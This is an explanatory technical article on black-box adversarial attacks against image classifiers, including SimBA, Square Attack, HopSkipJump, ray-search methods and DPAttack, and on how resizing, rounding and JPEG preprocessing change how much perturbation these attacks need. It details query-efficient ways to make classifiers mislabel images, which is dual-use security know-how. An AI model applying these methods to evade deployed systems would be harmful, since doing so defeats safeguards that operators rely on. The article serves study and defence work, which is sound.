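# Black-box adversarial attacks that survive image preprocessing and stay hard to see

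## What is a black-box attack, and what does preprocessing do to an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Nearly all classifiers are now neural networks. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the picture, usually slightly, so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person still recognizes what the picture shows. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers described similar attacks on simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute (NIST, 2025).

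Those first methods need the network's internals, which outsiders seldom have. A black-box attacker works without them, sometimes by sending images to the classifier and reading its outputs, and sometimes without querying it at all. Preprocessing is a second obstacle. The system around a deployed network crops, shrinks or compresses each image before the network receives it, and a carefully computed change may no longer work afterward.

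### The definition, and how to measure a change

Write x for the original image, with every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Write f for the classifier under attack (the target model) and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\leq\epsilon.$$

The double bars stand for the size of the perturbation, which can be at most ε. Without this limit, replacing the cat photo with a photo of a dog would meet the definition. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, compares f(x + δ) with the true label rather than with f(x). The two definitions agree whenever the classifier labelled the original image correctly, and experimenters normally start from such images.

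"Size" has three common meanings here:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

L0 counts the values that changed, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. For an image of four pixel values, the perturbation (0.05, −0.05, 0.02, 0) has an L0 size of 3, an L2 size of about 0.073 and an L∞ size of 0.05. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255, so a change of 0.05 is 0.05 × 255 = 12.75, or about 13 levels.

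L2 and L∞ can differ greatly on a real image. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 0.05 gives an L∞ of 0.05 and an L2 of 19.4. Changing only 100 values, by 0.5 each, lowers L2 to 5 but makes L∞ ten times larger. A reader therefore cannot rank two attacks when one paper gives only L2 and the other only L∞.

The perturbation budget ε is usually a limit on L∞, the largest change to any one pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and sets ε to 16/255, about 0.063. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) allows 0.1. An experimenter can fix ε and report the success rate, which is the share of images that end up with a wrong label. Another option is to let the attack keep shrinking the perturbation until the queries run out,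 then report its final L2 size, called the adversarial distance. A smaller distance means a stronger attack.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label t that the attacker chose beforehand, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, which is much harder to meet. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, ran both versions of HopSkipJump, a well-known attack that uses only labels, against the same classifier. The average adversarial distance was 3.6 for the untargeted attack and 32.2 for the targeted one. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, these distances correspond to changes of roughly 2 and 21 grey levels per value.

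### What the attacker knows

| Attacker | Information from the target model | Queries before the final image |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything: architecture, parameters, gradients | No need for any |
| Score-based | Confidence scores for the labels | Yes |
| Decision-based (hard-label) | The predicted label only | Yes |
| Transfer | None; the attacker owns a surrogate model | None |

The gradient in the first row is a list with one number per pixel value, giving how fast the classifier's error grows as that value increases. A white-box attacker can use it to see immediately which direction of change is best. Few real attackers have the gradient, but defenders still test against white-box attacks because these are the worst case.

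A score-based attacker can estimate the gradient from changes in the classifier's confidence. If a small change to the image lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.91 to 0.90, that change helps the attack. A decision-based attacker sees only the label, which stays "cat" until the image crosses the boundary into another class, so these attacks usually work along that boundary. A targeted decision-based attack needs to start from an image already classified as the target class. In *GuidedRay* (2026), for instance, the attacker has at least one image that the classifier labels as the target t, and must bring the perturbation under a limit ε within a budget of Q queries.

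A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, their own stand-in for the target model, and hopes that the target makes the same mistake, as networks trained on similar tasks often do. In the strictest version, which *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) calls "no-box", the attacker must build the surrogate from only a handful of images they collected themselves.

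Many vision services do not fit these rows because they return scores for only the top few labels. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to this setting. The result beat earlier attacks of its kind but did worse than the best label-only attacks, even though the extra scores should help an attacker. They attribute this to researchers having worked far more on the two extremes, where a service returns either every score or only a label. There are also hybrid attacks, which use a surrogate to decide which queries to send.

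Suya and colleagues mention rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons for an attacker to limit queries. Estimates of how many queries an attack needs vary. NIST puts recent black-box techniques at typically under 1,000, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives tens of thousands as a frequent figure for decision-based attacks. Both can be right, since the number depends on the attacker's goal. With one targeted label-only attack, Sitawarin and colleagues saw the adversarial distance level off only after about 10,000 queries, but an attacker who accepts a larger perturbation can stop well before that.

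### What happens to the image on the way in

A preprocessor is any operation t that the system applies to an image before the network receives it. The attacker controls x + δ, but the network receives t(x + δ), so the label is f(t(x + δ)).

PyTorch's *resnet50* page documents typical preprocessing. The software resizes the picture to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and then shifts and scales each colour channel by fixed constants. A newer set of weights for the same network resizes to 232 instead. PyTorch warns users that there is no standard recipe and that the wrong one can lower accuracy. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes the longer process used in face recognition, where the system finds the face, locates five landmarks on it, rotates and scales the picture until the landmarks fit a template,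 and crops it.

Cropping a 256 × 256 image to its central 224 × 224 region removes a border containing 23% of the pixels, so any changes the attacker made there have no effect. If the crop differs from the one the attacker expected, the rest of the perturbation also moves to new positions.

Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel out of each block and ignores the others, so when a 1024 × 1024 photograph shrinks to 224 × 224, only about one pixel in 21 affects the result. Bilinear and bicubic resizing compute each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. If the perturbation raises one pixel's value and lowers its neighbour's, averaging can cancel the two changes.

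Quantisation rounds each value to a fixed set of levels. With 4 bits per value, there are 16 levels, spaced 17 grey levels apart. A pixel at 96 rounds to 102. Adding 13 makes it 109, which also rounds to 102, so the perturbation disappears. But a pixel at 100 rounds to 102, and adding 13 makes it 113, which rounds to 119, so the change grows from 13 to 17. Saving an ordinary 8-bit file also rounds values, but more finely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a computed change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level and is lost to rounding.

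JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into small blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from slow gradients to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the fine ones, whose loss people barely notice. Many perturbations look like fine speckle and are made up of those fine patterns. According to *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), 56.5% of such high-frequency perturbation energy survives compression at quality 50, on a scale that runs to 100. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that compression can help an attacker who perturbs the image after compression, at equal perturbation budgets. However, the budgets may not have been equal, because the paper's default settings for a basic one-step attack list ε = 0.01 on ordinary images and 0.02 on JPEG-compressed ones.

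Some systems add noise to an image by drawing a small random number for every pixel value and adding it. This doesn't remove the perturbation, but it makes the system's answers less reliable. If an image lies close to the boundary between two labels, submitting it twice can return two different labels. A decision-based attack sends most of its queries near that boundary.

A learned denoiser is a neural network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. It redraws the image according to what clean pictures usually look like, and it may remove a perturbation as if it were noise. Neural compression, which uses trained networks in place of JPEG, has a similar effect. The heaviest of these methods, diffusion purification, deliberately adds noise and then uses an image-generating network to remove it step by step. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that this neutralises perturbations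 aimed at classifiers as well as those aimed at image-editing models. However, the classifier attacks in that test targeted a network with no purifier in front of it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) also cites several studies to argue that AutoAttack, the test suite used for that result, tends to overstate how robust diffusion-based defences are. The reported protection is therefore probably an upper limit.

### Routine steps and deliberate defences

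Most of these operations are used for practical reasons unrelated to security. Networks accept one input size, image files hold 8 bits per value, and websites compress uploads to save storage. But these operations can still hinder an attacker. In experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues, adding one step such as resizing or compression raised the average distance between the original and adversarial images from 3.7 to 28.5 for a standard attack.

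A preprocessing defence is a step added to remove or disturb perturbations, and it can be the same operation as ordinary preprocessing. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses JPEG at quality 75 and rounding to 3 bits as defences, along with three heavier methods. The first averages the classifier's answers over 30 random crops. The second, total variance minimisation, keeps a random subset of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest picture that fits them. The third, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a collection of a million small patches cut from clean photographs. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) lists two more widely used defences, Gaussian blur and the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

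With the random crops, Guo and colleagues' classifier got 40–60% of adversarial images right, compared with 76% of clean ones. This was an improvement, but the attacker knew the network but did not know about the defence. Six years later, Sitawarin and colleagues called preprocessing defences largely ineffective against white-box attackers. An unaware attack takes no account of the preprocessor, while a preprocessor-aware attack uses knowledge of it. Much of the disagreement about whether preprocessing works arises because researchers tested different kinds of attack.

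### What an attack designer has to balance

Even without preprocessing, an attack's designer must balance four things: the number of queries, the success rate, the visibility of the change, and the region of the image that changes. Improving one usually worsens another. A larger ε raises the success rate but makes the change easier to see. More queries allow a smaller perturbation but cost money and attract attention. Confining the change to the main object leaves fewer values to search and the background unchanged, but it puts the whole change where a viewer is likely to look.

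Surviving preprocessing is a further demand, and it conflicts most directly with staying hard to see, because compression discards the fine detail that people overlook. Panebianco and colleagues found this conflict in one attack, SimBA-DCT. It did well on visual stealth, but only 1.33% of its images kept their effect after JPEG compression.

### Who needs to know this

People who test deployed systems need this knowledge because they may learn little about a product from a result on the bare network. Real attackers also often use cruder methods than those in the research literature. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked uncertain, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring instead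 of optimisation. Designers of defences need this knowledge too, because many defences have passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

The last group consists of attackers who do not wish to harm anyone. They perturb their own photographs before posting them, so that face recognition systems cannot match them. *Fawkes* (2020), an early tool of this kind, reported complete protection against widely used commercial models but acknowledged that later workarounds might undo it. Ordinary preprocessing can also undo much of such protection. When Parlayıcı and colleagues passed photographs protected by a standard transfer attack through a realistic detect, align and crop pipeline, the share that escaped recognition fell from 54.8% to 24.3%.

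## How does an attack find a perturbation using only queries?

An attacker who lacks the gradient but sees confidence scores can measure it one pixel value at a time: raise the value slightly, submit the image, and note how the confidence moves. For a 224 × 224 colour image, with its 150,528 values, that takes more than 150,000 queries. A more accurate version, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) sets out, moves each value both up and down:

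$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Here L is the number the attacker wants to lower, such as the confidence in the correct label, h is a small step, and e_i has a 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. Estimating one gradient takes two queries per value, or 301,056 in total, and the gradient changes as the image changes. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for one commercial service, so a single gradient would cost about $450. *ZOO* (2017), an early attack built on this formula, saves queries by updating small batches of values at a time and by shrinking the search space on large images, though later attacks save far more.

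### Random directions

Instead of changing one value, the attacker can change all of them at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image, which takes far fewer queries than the value-by-value method. *Output Randomization* (2021), a paper about defences, writes the estimate as

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i .$$

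Each bracket compares two queries, one on either side of x along a random noise image u_i, so it measures how steeply L rises in that direction. The attacker multiplies each noise image by its slope and averages the results over all m images. This gradient estimate takes 2m queries, however many pixels the image has. The attacker then moves every value a fixed amount against the sign of its estimated gradient, trims any change larger than ε, and estimates again.

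The estimate is poor, though. With m random directions in d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages about m/d. Fifty directions on a 224 × 224 image give a cosine of about 0.018, or an angle of about 89 degrees. The attack still works because even slight alignment with the gradient lowers L a little, and the attacker takes many steps. But doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries, unless the attacker can make d smaller.

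Prior knowledge of the gradient also helps. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and the gradient changes little from one step to the next. *Prior Convictions* (2018) uses both facts to estimate the gradient and reports a two- to sixfold improvement in success rate and query efficiency. In a later comparison by Guo and colleagues, its method, Bandits, averaged 5,251 queries per image, compared with 28,174 for plain random directions, although both failed on 15–20% of the images.

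### SimBA: one direction at a time

SimBA, the attack that Guo and colleagues proposed in the same paper, does without a gradient estimate. The attacker chooses a step size s and a set of directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Then:

1. Pick an unused direction q at random and submit the image with s·q added.
2. If the confidence in the correct label falls, keep the change.
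3. If it doesn't, submit the image with s·q subtracted, and keep that change if the confidence falls.
4. If neither helps, drop q. Return to step 1 until the label changes.

Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are at right angles, no step undoes an earlier one, and after T steps the perturbation has an L2 size of at most s√T. With the paper's setting of s = 0.2, 400 steps give a size of at most 4. Halving s allows four times as many steps within the same size limit, so a smaller step size can require many more queries.

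The choice of directions determines what the perturbation looks like. In the simplest set, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. Each step changes that value by 0.2, or 51 grey levels, which leaves sharp specks scattered across an otherwise unchanged picture. The other set, used in SimBA-DCT, consists of wave patterns like those in JPEG, but spanning the whole picture. The attacker starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. Each step changes a typical pixel by only about a quarter of a grey level, and the steps add up to faint ripples across the image.

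On large pictures, an attack needs fewer queries if it changes low frequencies instead of single pixel values. For a sample photograph from ImageNet, the standard test collection with 1,000 classes, adding or subtracting a low-frequency direction lowered the confidence in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for single pixel values. Over 1,000 ImageNet images and a widely used network, ResNet-50, the median attack took 582 queries with frequencies and 944 with pixels, and the average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.06 with frequencies and 3.98 with pixels. The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, where attacks took an average of 353 queries with frequencies and 322 with pixels. Its pictures measure only 32 × 32 pixels and have 3,072 values to search, so there are fewer queries to save.

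Restricting the search to low frequencies also lowered the success rate when the attacker needed one particular wrong label, from 100% of images for the pixel version to 96.5% for the frequency version. Some images apparently have no suitable perturbation among the low frequencies, or none that this search can reach. A more sophisticated fixed set of directions doesn't seem to help much. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built one from the main patterns in gradients, and it did about as well as a tuned set of low frequencies.

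### Square Attack: the full budget from the start

SimBA starts from the clean image and lets the perturbation grow, while *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts with the largest change its L∞ budget ε allows. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random. Each later step picks a square at a random position and resets every value inside it to its clean value plus or minus ε, with one random sign per colour channel. The attacker then uses one query to measure the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and keeps the square only if the margin shrinks. On a 224-pixel-wide picture, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink on a fixed schedule to 3 pixels.

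Square changes suit convolutional networks, which begin by sliding small filters over the image. A change affects a filter most when it fills the filter's whole window. If the attacker may alter 36 pixels and the filters are 3 × 3, a 6 × 6 square fills 16 windows completely, a 3 × 12 rectangle fills 10, and a 2 × 18 strip fills none.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared three versions of their attack on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign reduced it to 73. All three versions succeeded on every image, so the reduction in queries came from the shape of the change alone. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

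The paper also compares SimBA-DCT with an L2 version of Square Attack, limiting each attack to an L2 perturbation size of 5 and 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on 0.7%. Their average query counts were close, at 582 and 616, but these averages include only successful attacks, and Square Attack's successes included the harder images. On images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT 563.

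The L∞ version is fast, but its perturbations are more visible because it moves nearly every value by the full ε. At ε = 0.05, this gives an L2 size of about 19, five or six times that of SimBA's perturbations. The stripes and coloured blocks also have hard edges, which make them easier to see.

### When the answer is only a label

The label changes only at the boundary, so decision-based attacks usually start beyond it. In Boundary Attack (2018), the first well-known method of this type, the attacker starts with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. Each step moves the image slightly in a random direction, at a constant distance from the original, and then slightly toward the original. The attacker keeps the step if the label still differs, so the image gradually moves along the boundary and closer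 to the original. This is slow. The comparison in the SimBA paper lists an average of 123,407 queries to reach an L2 size of 5.98 on ImageNet.

HopSkipJump (2020) replaces the random drift with an estimated direction:

1. Take the line between the original image and the current mislabelled one, and halve it repeatedly to find where the label changes. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
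2. Submit many copies of the boundary image, each with a little random noise. Count a noise image as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it is right, and average them all. The result points roughly straight across the boundary, away from the correct label.
3. Step in that direction, then return to step 1.

Losing the scores does less damage to the estimate than one might expect. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate how well an average of this kind, built from signs alone, agrees with the true gradient g. For q random directions at right angles to one another, the expected squared cosine is

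$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos^2(\hat g,g)\bigr]=\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right).$$

For large q this is about 64% of the q/d that exact slopes would give. The number of dimensions, d, matters much more.

### Ray search

HopSkipJump follows a point along the boundary, whereas ray search works outward from the original image. For any direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance at which the label first changes:

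$$g(\theta)=\min\left\{r>0:\ f\!\left(x+r\,\tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right)\neq f(x)\right\}.$$

The attacker wants the direction with the smallest g. Measuring g takes a binary search of many queries, but checking whether a new direction beats the old one takes only one. The attacker moves the old distance along the new direction and checks the label there. If the label is wrong, the new direction crosses the boundary sooner. Sign-OPT (2020) applies this test to about 200 random variations of the current direction and combines the results into an estimated gradient of g. ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum by estimating the gradient at a point slightly ahead, extrapolated from earlier steps.

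For L∞ budgets, RayS (2020) searches only for the sign of each value's change, because successful perturbations tend to use the full ±ε on almost every value. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The attacker starts with all signs positive, which brightens the picture, and measures the distance to the boundary. The attacker then flips the first half of the signs, keeps the flip only if the boundary gets closer, and does the same with the second half, then with quarters, eighths and so on. Getting down to single values takes about 17 halvings, but a successful attack can stop much earlier.

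A later method, ADBA, tests two flips at the current distance and makes further queries only when both give a wrong label. Both methods change every value in the picture by the same amount, and long runs of consecutive values change in the same direction. If the software stores the picture row by row, these runs appear as horizontal bands.

### Searching fewer dimensions

The large blocks in RayS and the low frequencies in SimBA both save queries by reducing the number of unknowns the attack has to determine. Suya and colleagues call an effective low-dimensional search space the key to score-based attacks that don't estimate gradients. Such a space helps at least as much when the attacker sees only labels.

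QEBA (2020) follows HopSkipJump's steps but draws its random directions from a smaller space. One version enlarges a small noise image to full size, another mixes only low frequencies, and a third combines a limited set of typical image patterns. Xu and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images of 299 × 299 pixels, against the network Inception-v4. QEBA's perturbations had an average L2 size of 16.5 after 2,000 queries, while HopSkipJump's still averaged 17.9 after 6,000. After 10,000 queries, the averages were 3.7 for QEBA and 11.7 for HopSkipJump.

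Their cleanest evidence comes from running ARS-OPT both ways. After 10,000 untargeted queries, it ended at 9.3 when searching all 268,203 values and at 3.9 when drawing random directions from a space of 56 × 56 pixels in three colours (9,408 dimensions).

By the cosine formula, cutting d by a factor of 28.5 multiplies the expected cosine by about 5.3, but only for the part of the gradient that lies inside the smaller space. If that part makes up less than about a fifth of the gradient's length, the restriction lowers the expected cosine. The gain suggests that a good deal of the gradient on natural photographs is smooth enough to lie inside the smaller space.

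The gain from searching a reduced space can vanish when the attacker has a better source of directions. Xu and colleagues also tested PARS-OPT, a hybrid that takes some of its directions from the gradients of two surrogate models. On Inception-v4, it reached 9.9 after 2,000 queries in the full space and 20.5 in the reduced one. After 10,000 queries, the full space was still slightly better, at 3.1 against 3.5.

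Searching a smaller space also changes how the perturbation looks. HopSkipJump's noise is fine-grained, while noise enlarged from a small grid forms soft blotches several pixels wide. An attacker can also search fewer dimensions by leaving part of the image unchanged, which affects where a viewer might notice the perturbation.

### Hard-label attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on label-only attacks has focused on finding a better starting direction and wasting fewer queries. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, does both under an L∞ budget. It first cuts the clean image into small blocks and measures how strongly each wave pattern varies from block to block. It then generates random noise with the same mix of patterns and keeps only the signs. This step uses no queries, yet on ResNet-50 the decision boundary was an average of 0.078 per value away along such directions, compared with 0.518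 along RayS's uniform brightening.

The noise is made of patches whose values all have the same sign. The search flips whole patches, whereas RayS would split them. A typical ImageNet picture has about 11,000 such patches with blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, compared with 150,528 separate values. The patches leave block-shaped marks in the picture.

Targeted attacks are harder to start because the attacker must find a direction that leads to one particular label. *GuidedRay* finds one using a photograph of the target class. The attacker randomly alters the photograph, for example by rotating it, and records whether each value is higher or lower than in the original image. These signs form a candidate direction, and one query at a suitable distance shows whether it leads to the target. Once a candidate passes, ordinary ray search shrinks the perturbation.

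The table gives the main results. Liu and colleagues offer two versions of their attack, and its figures for their attack are from the version that picks its block size during the attack. The other version uses the block size that scored best on average over the tested query budgets, which may slightly inflate its results.

| Attack | Goal and limit | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, Liu and colleagues | Any wrong label, L∞ ≤ 0.05 | 200 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 | 55.0% at 50 queries, 66.0% at 100, 97.5% at 1,000 |
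| *GuidedRay* | One chosen label, L∞ ≤ 0.2 | 1,000 ImageNet images, DenseNet-121 | 17.1% at 500 queries, 24.6% at 1,000, 40.2% at 5,000 |
| *GuidedRay* | One chosen label, L∞ ≤ 0.03 | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-50 | 14.4% at 500 queries, 31.3% at 1,000, 81.0% at 5,000 |
| ARS-OPT, Xu and colleagues | Any wrong label, average change of about 8 grey levels | 1,000 ImageNet images, CLIP | 16.2% at 2,000 queries, 30.7% at 10,000 |
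| PARS-OPT with two surrogates, Xu and colleagues | As for ARS-OPT | As for ARS-OPT | 48.7% at 2,000 queries, 78.8% at 10,000 |

CLIP, the target in the last two rows, is a large model trained on pictures with their captions.

The thousandfold gap between DPAttack's 50 or 100 queries and Boundary Attack's 123,407 is not a like-for-like comparison, because Boundary Attack reached an L2 size of about 6, while a DPAttack perturbation at the full 0.05 has an L2 size of about 19. DPAttack's gain over its direct competitors is smaller but clear. At 100 queries, ADBA succeeded on 49.5% of the same images and RayS on 25.0%. By 1,000 queries ADBA had reached 93.5%, so most of DPAttack's advantage is at very low query budgets. Low budgets also matter because services can flag long runs of near-identical queries, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*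 notes that decision-based attacks need many such queries.

HopSkipJump reaches only 21% success after 5,000 queries in the same test, but this reflects the test's fixed L∞ limit more than a weakness in the attack. Suya and colleagues observe that gradient-estimating methods are better at finding the smallest possible perturbation, while gradient-free searches do better under a fixed limit, especially in L∞. A perturbation with a small L2 size can still exceed 0.05 at a few pixels and count as a failure.

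The targeted results are far weaker, even though *GuidedRay* allows an easily visible change of 51 grey levels per value on ImageNet. RayS never succeeded there within 5,000 queries, because its uniform starting direction didn't lead to the target. Using 30 photographs of the target class instead of one raised GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where any wrong label counts, GuidedRay did barely better than RayS (93.9% against 93.4%, at ε = 0.03).

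One of the paper's supporting figures is hard to reconcile with the others. The one-query test reportedly accepted 47.2% of the directions taken from unaltered target photographs on ImageNet, but checking 200 distances along each of these directions found the target in only 10.1% of cases. The success rates don't depend on either number because they come from complete attacks.

All three papers also attack defended models. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. Xu and colleagues report that their attack did best among those they compared, both on adversarially trained networks and on models with a newer defence, MIMIR. Against an adversarially trained network, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries and RayS on 44.5%. The difference is eight images out of 200, too few to rank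 the two with confidence.

On CIFAR-10, *GuidedRay*'s success rate fell much further, from 81.0% to 5.7% at the same limit and 5,000 queries, against both adversarial training and a variant called TRADES. None of the four other attacks in that test exceeded 1.3%. *GuidedRay* tested no preprocessing defence, although a preprocessor can erase the small differences between queries that all these searches depend on.

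## Why does a preprocessing step weaken an attack?

A preprocessor t turns many different images into the same processed image. If t(x₁) = t(x₂), the classifier receives the same input for both images and returns the same label. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries on images that differ from earlier ones only in ways the preprocessor erases, so the results provide no new information. The attacker also wastes perturbation, because the erased part adds to the L2 size without affecting the label.

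Sitawarin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that takes a single pixel as input and applies a threshold of 0.5. Before classification, a resize step reduces a 2 × 2 image to its top-left pixel. An attacker who knows about the resize can change the label from white to black by changing that pixel by 0.5, for an L2 size of 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know might change all four pixels by 0.5, which also changes the label but doubles the L2 size to √(4 × 0.5²) = 1.

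### Predicting the cost of a resize

Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 keeps 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, or 4.8%. HopSkipJump adds random noise to the whole image over many queries, then averages the noise images, weighting each by the label the model returns. Every query still alters the kept pixels, so it should reveal about as much about them as a query to the network without resizing. But the average also contains leftover noise on the 95.2% of pixels that resizing discards. When the attack moves the image back toward the original, it shrinks the changes to kept and discarded pixels in the same proportion, so some of the useless changes remain.

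If the changes have the same typical size everywhere, the whole perturbation exceeds its useful part by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1024^2}{224^2}}=\frac{1024}{224}\approx 4.57.$$

HopSkipJump ended at an average distance of 3.6 on the network without the resize. From that, the expected distance with the resize is 16.5, which is what Sitawarin and colleagues measured. When they used an attack that accounted for the resize by leaving the discarded pixels unchanged, the distance fell to 3.7.

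The preprocessing would weaken an attack like SimBA, which changes one pixel value at a time, mostly by making it waste queries. Only about one in 21 of the directions it could try would change a pixel that the preprocessing keeps, and the rest could not affect the model's confidence.

Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 follows the same rule with a smaller factor, 256/224 = 1.14. This factor predicts a distance of 4.1, and the measured distance was 4.2.

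Bilinear resizing weakens the attack more. Each new pixel is a weighted average of four old ones in a 2 × 2 block, so at this scale the software still ignores most of the image, and the averaging also makes independent changes partly cancel. The two weights along each side of the block are a and 1 − a, and a² + (1 − a)² averages 2/3. Over both sides, the squared size of random noise falls to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of its original value, so its size falls to 2/3. The attacker needs 1.5 times as much noise to compensate, which raises the factor from 4.57 to 6.86.

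| Step in front of the network | Predicted factor | Predicted distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 1.14 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 256 to 224 | 1.14 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 512 to 224 | 2.29 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1024 to 224 | 4.57 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Bilinear, 512 to 224 | 3.43 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 6.86 | 24.7 | 25.5 |

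The bilinear rule sometimes overestimates the distance. For resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, it predicts 6.2, but the measured distance was 5.1, probably because neighbouring pixels in the resized image are then computed from many of the same original pixels. For targeted HopSkipJump at 1024 pixels, it predicts 221, but the measured distance was 188. A targeted perturbation may still contain smooth remains of the photograph the attack started from, which averaging barely changes.

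QEBA's results are consistent with that explanation. It enlarges its noise from a small grid, so neighbouring pixels change together and there is little to cancel. Its distance was almost the same with nearest-neighbour resizing (90.5) as with bilinear (90.3), while targeted HopSkipJump's distance rose from 153.4 with nearest-neighbour to 188.4 with bilinear.

A larger distance doesn't always mean a worse-looking picture, though. A distance of 16.5 on a 1024 × 1024 colour image and a distance of 3.6 on a 224 × 224 image both equal 2.4 grey levels per value, so the noise looks equally faint. The unaware attacker has, however, missed the chance to leave 95% of the pixels untouched. With bilinear resizing, the change per value grows to about 3.7 levels.

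### Rounding and compression

Quantisation and JPEG don't discard a fixed set of pixels, so no equally simple ratio describes their effect. With 4 bits per value, and values spread evenly, a change of 2.4 grey levels moves only about one value in seven to a different permitted level. Rounding erases the change in the others. The label then depends only on the few values that moved, but the attacker's average counts every value in the noise image. If the noise is weak enough, no value moves and the query repeats an earlier one. JPEG causes a similar problem by rounding the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values.

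Sitawarin and colleagues ran all these tests on ResNet-18, a fairly small network trained on ImageNet. They used 1,000 random test images and, unless they say otherwise, 5,000 queries per image. They also tried several settings for each attack and reported the best result, which favours the unaware attacks. Untargeted HopSkipJump ended at a distance of 9.7 with 4-bit quantisation and 9.2 with JPEG at quality 60. The image stays at 224 × 224 in these two tests, so the distances compare directly with 3.6, and the change per value is more than two and a half times as large. Milder preprocessing weakened the attack less. The distance was 5.0 with 8-bit quantisation and 8.9 with JPEG at quality 80, while JPEG at quality 100 didn't weaken the attack at all, with a distance of 3.5.

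Tuning strongly affects how much preprocessing weakens an attack. At its default step size, HopSkipJump ended at 29.1 with 8-bit quantisation, the rounding used in ordinary image files. The best settings used far larger steps, probably because preprocessing removes small changes before they reach the network. The paper's headline comparison, a rise from 3.7 to 28.5, matches the default attack on nearest-neighbour resizing, and tuning lowers the 28.5 to 16.5. So part of the weakening usually attributed to preprocessing comes from unsuitable attack settings, which an attacker can fix by using some queries for tuning, without knowing what the preprocessor is.

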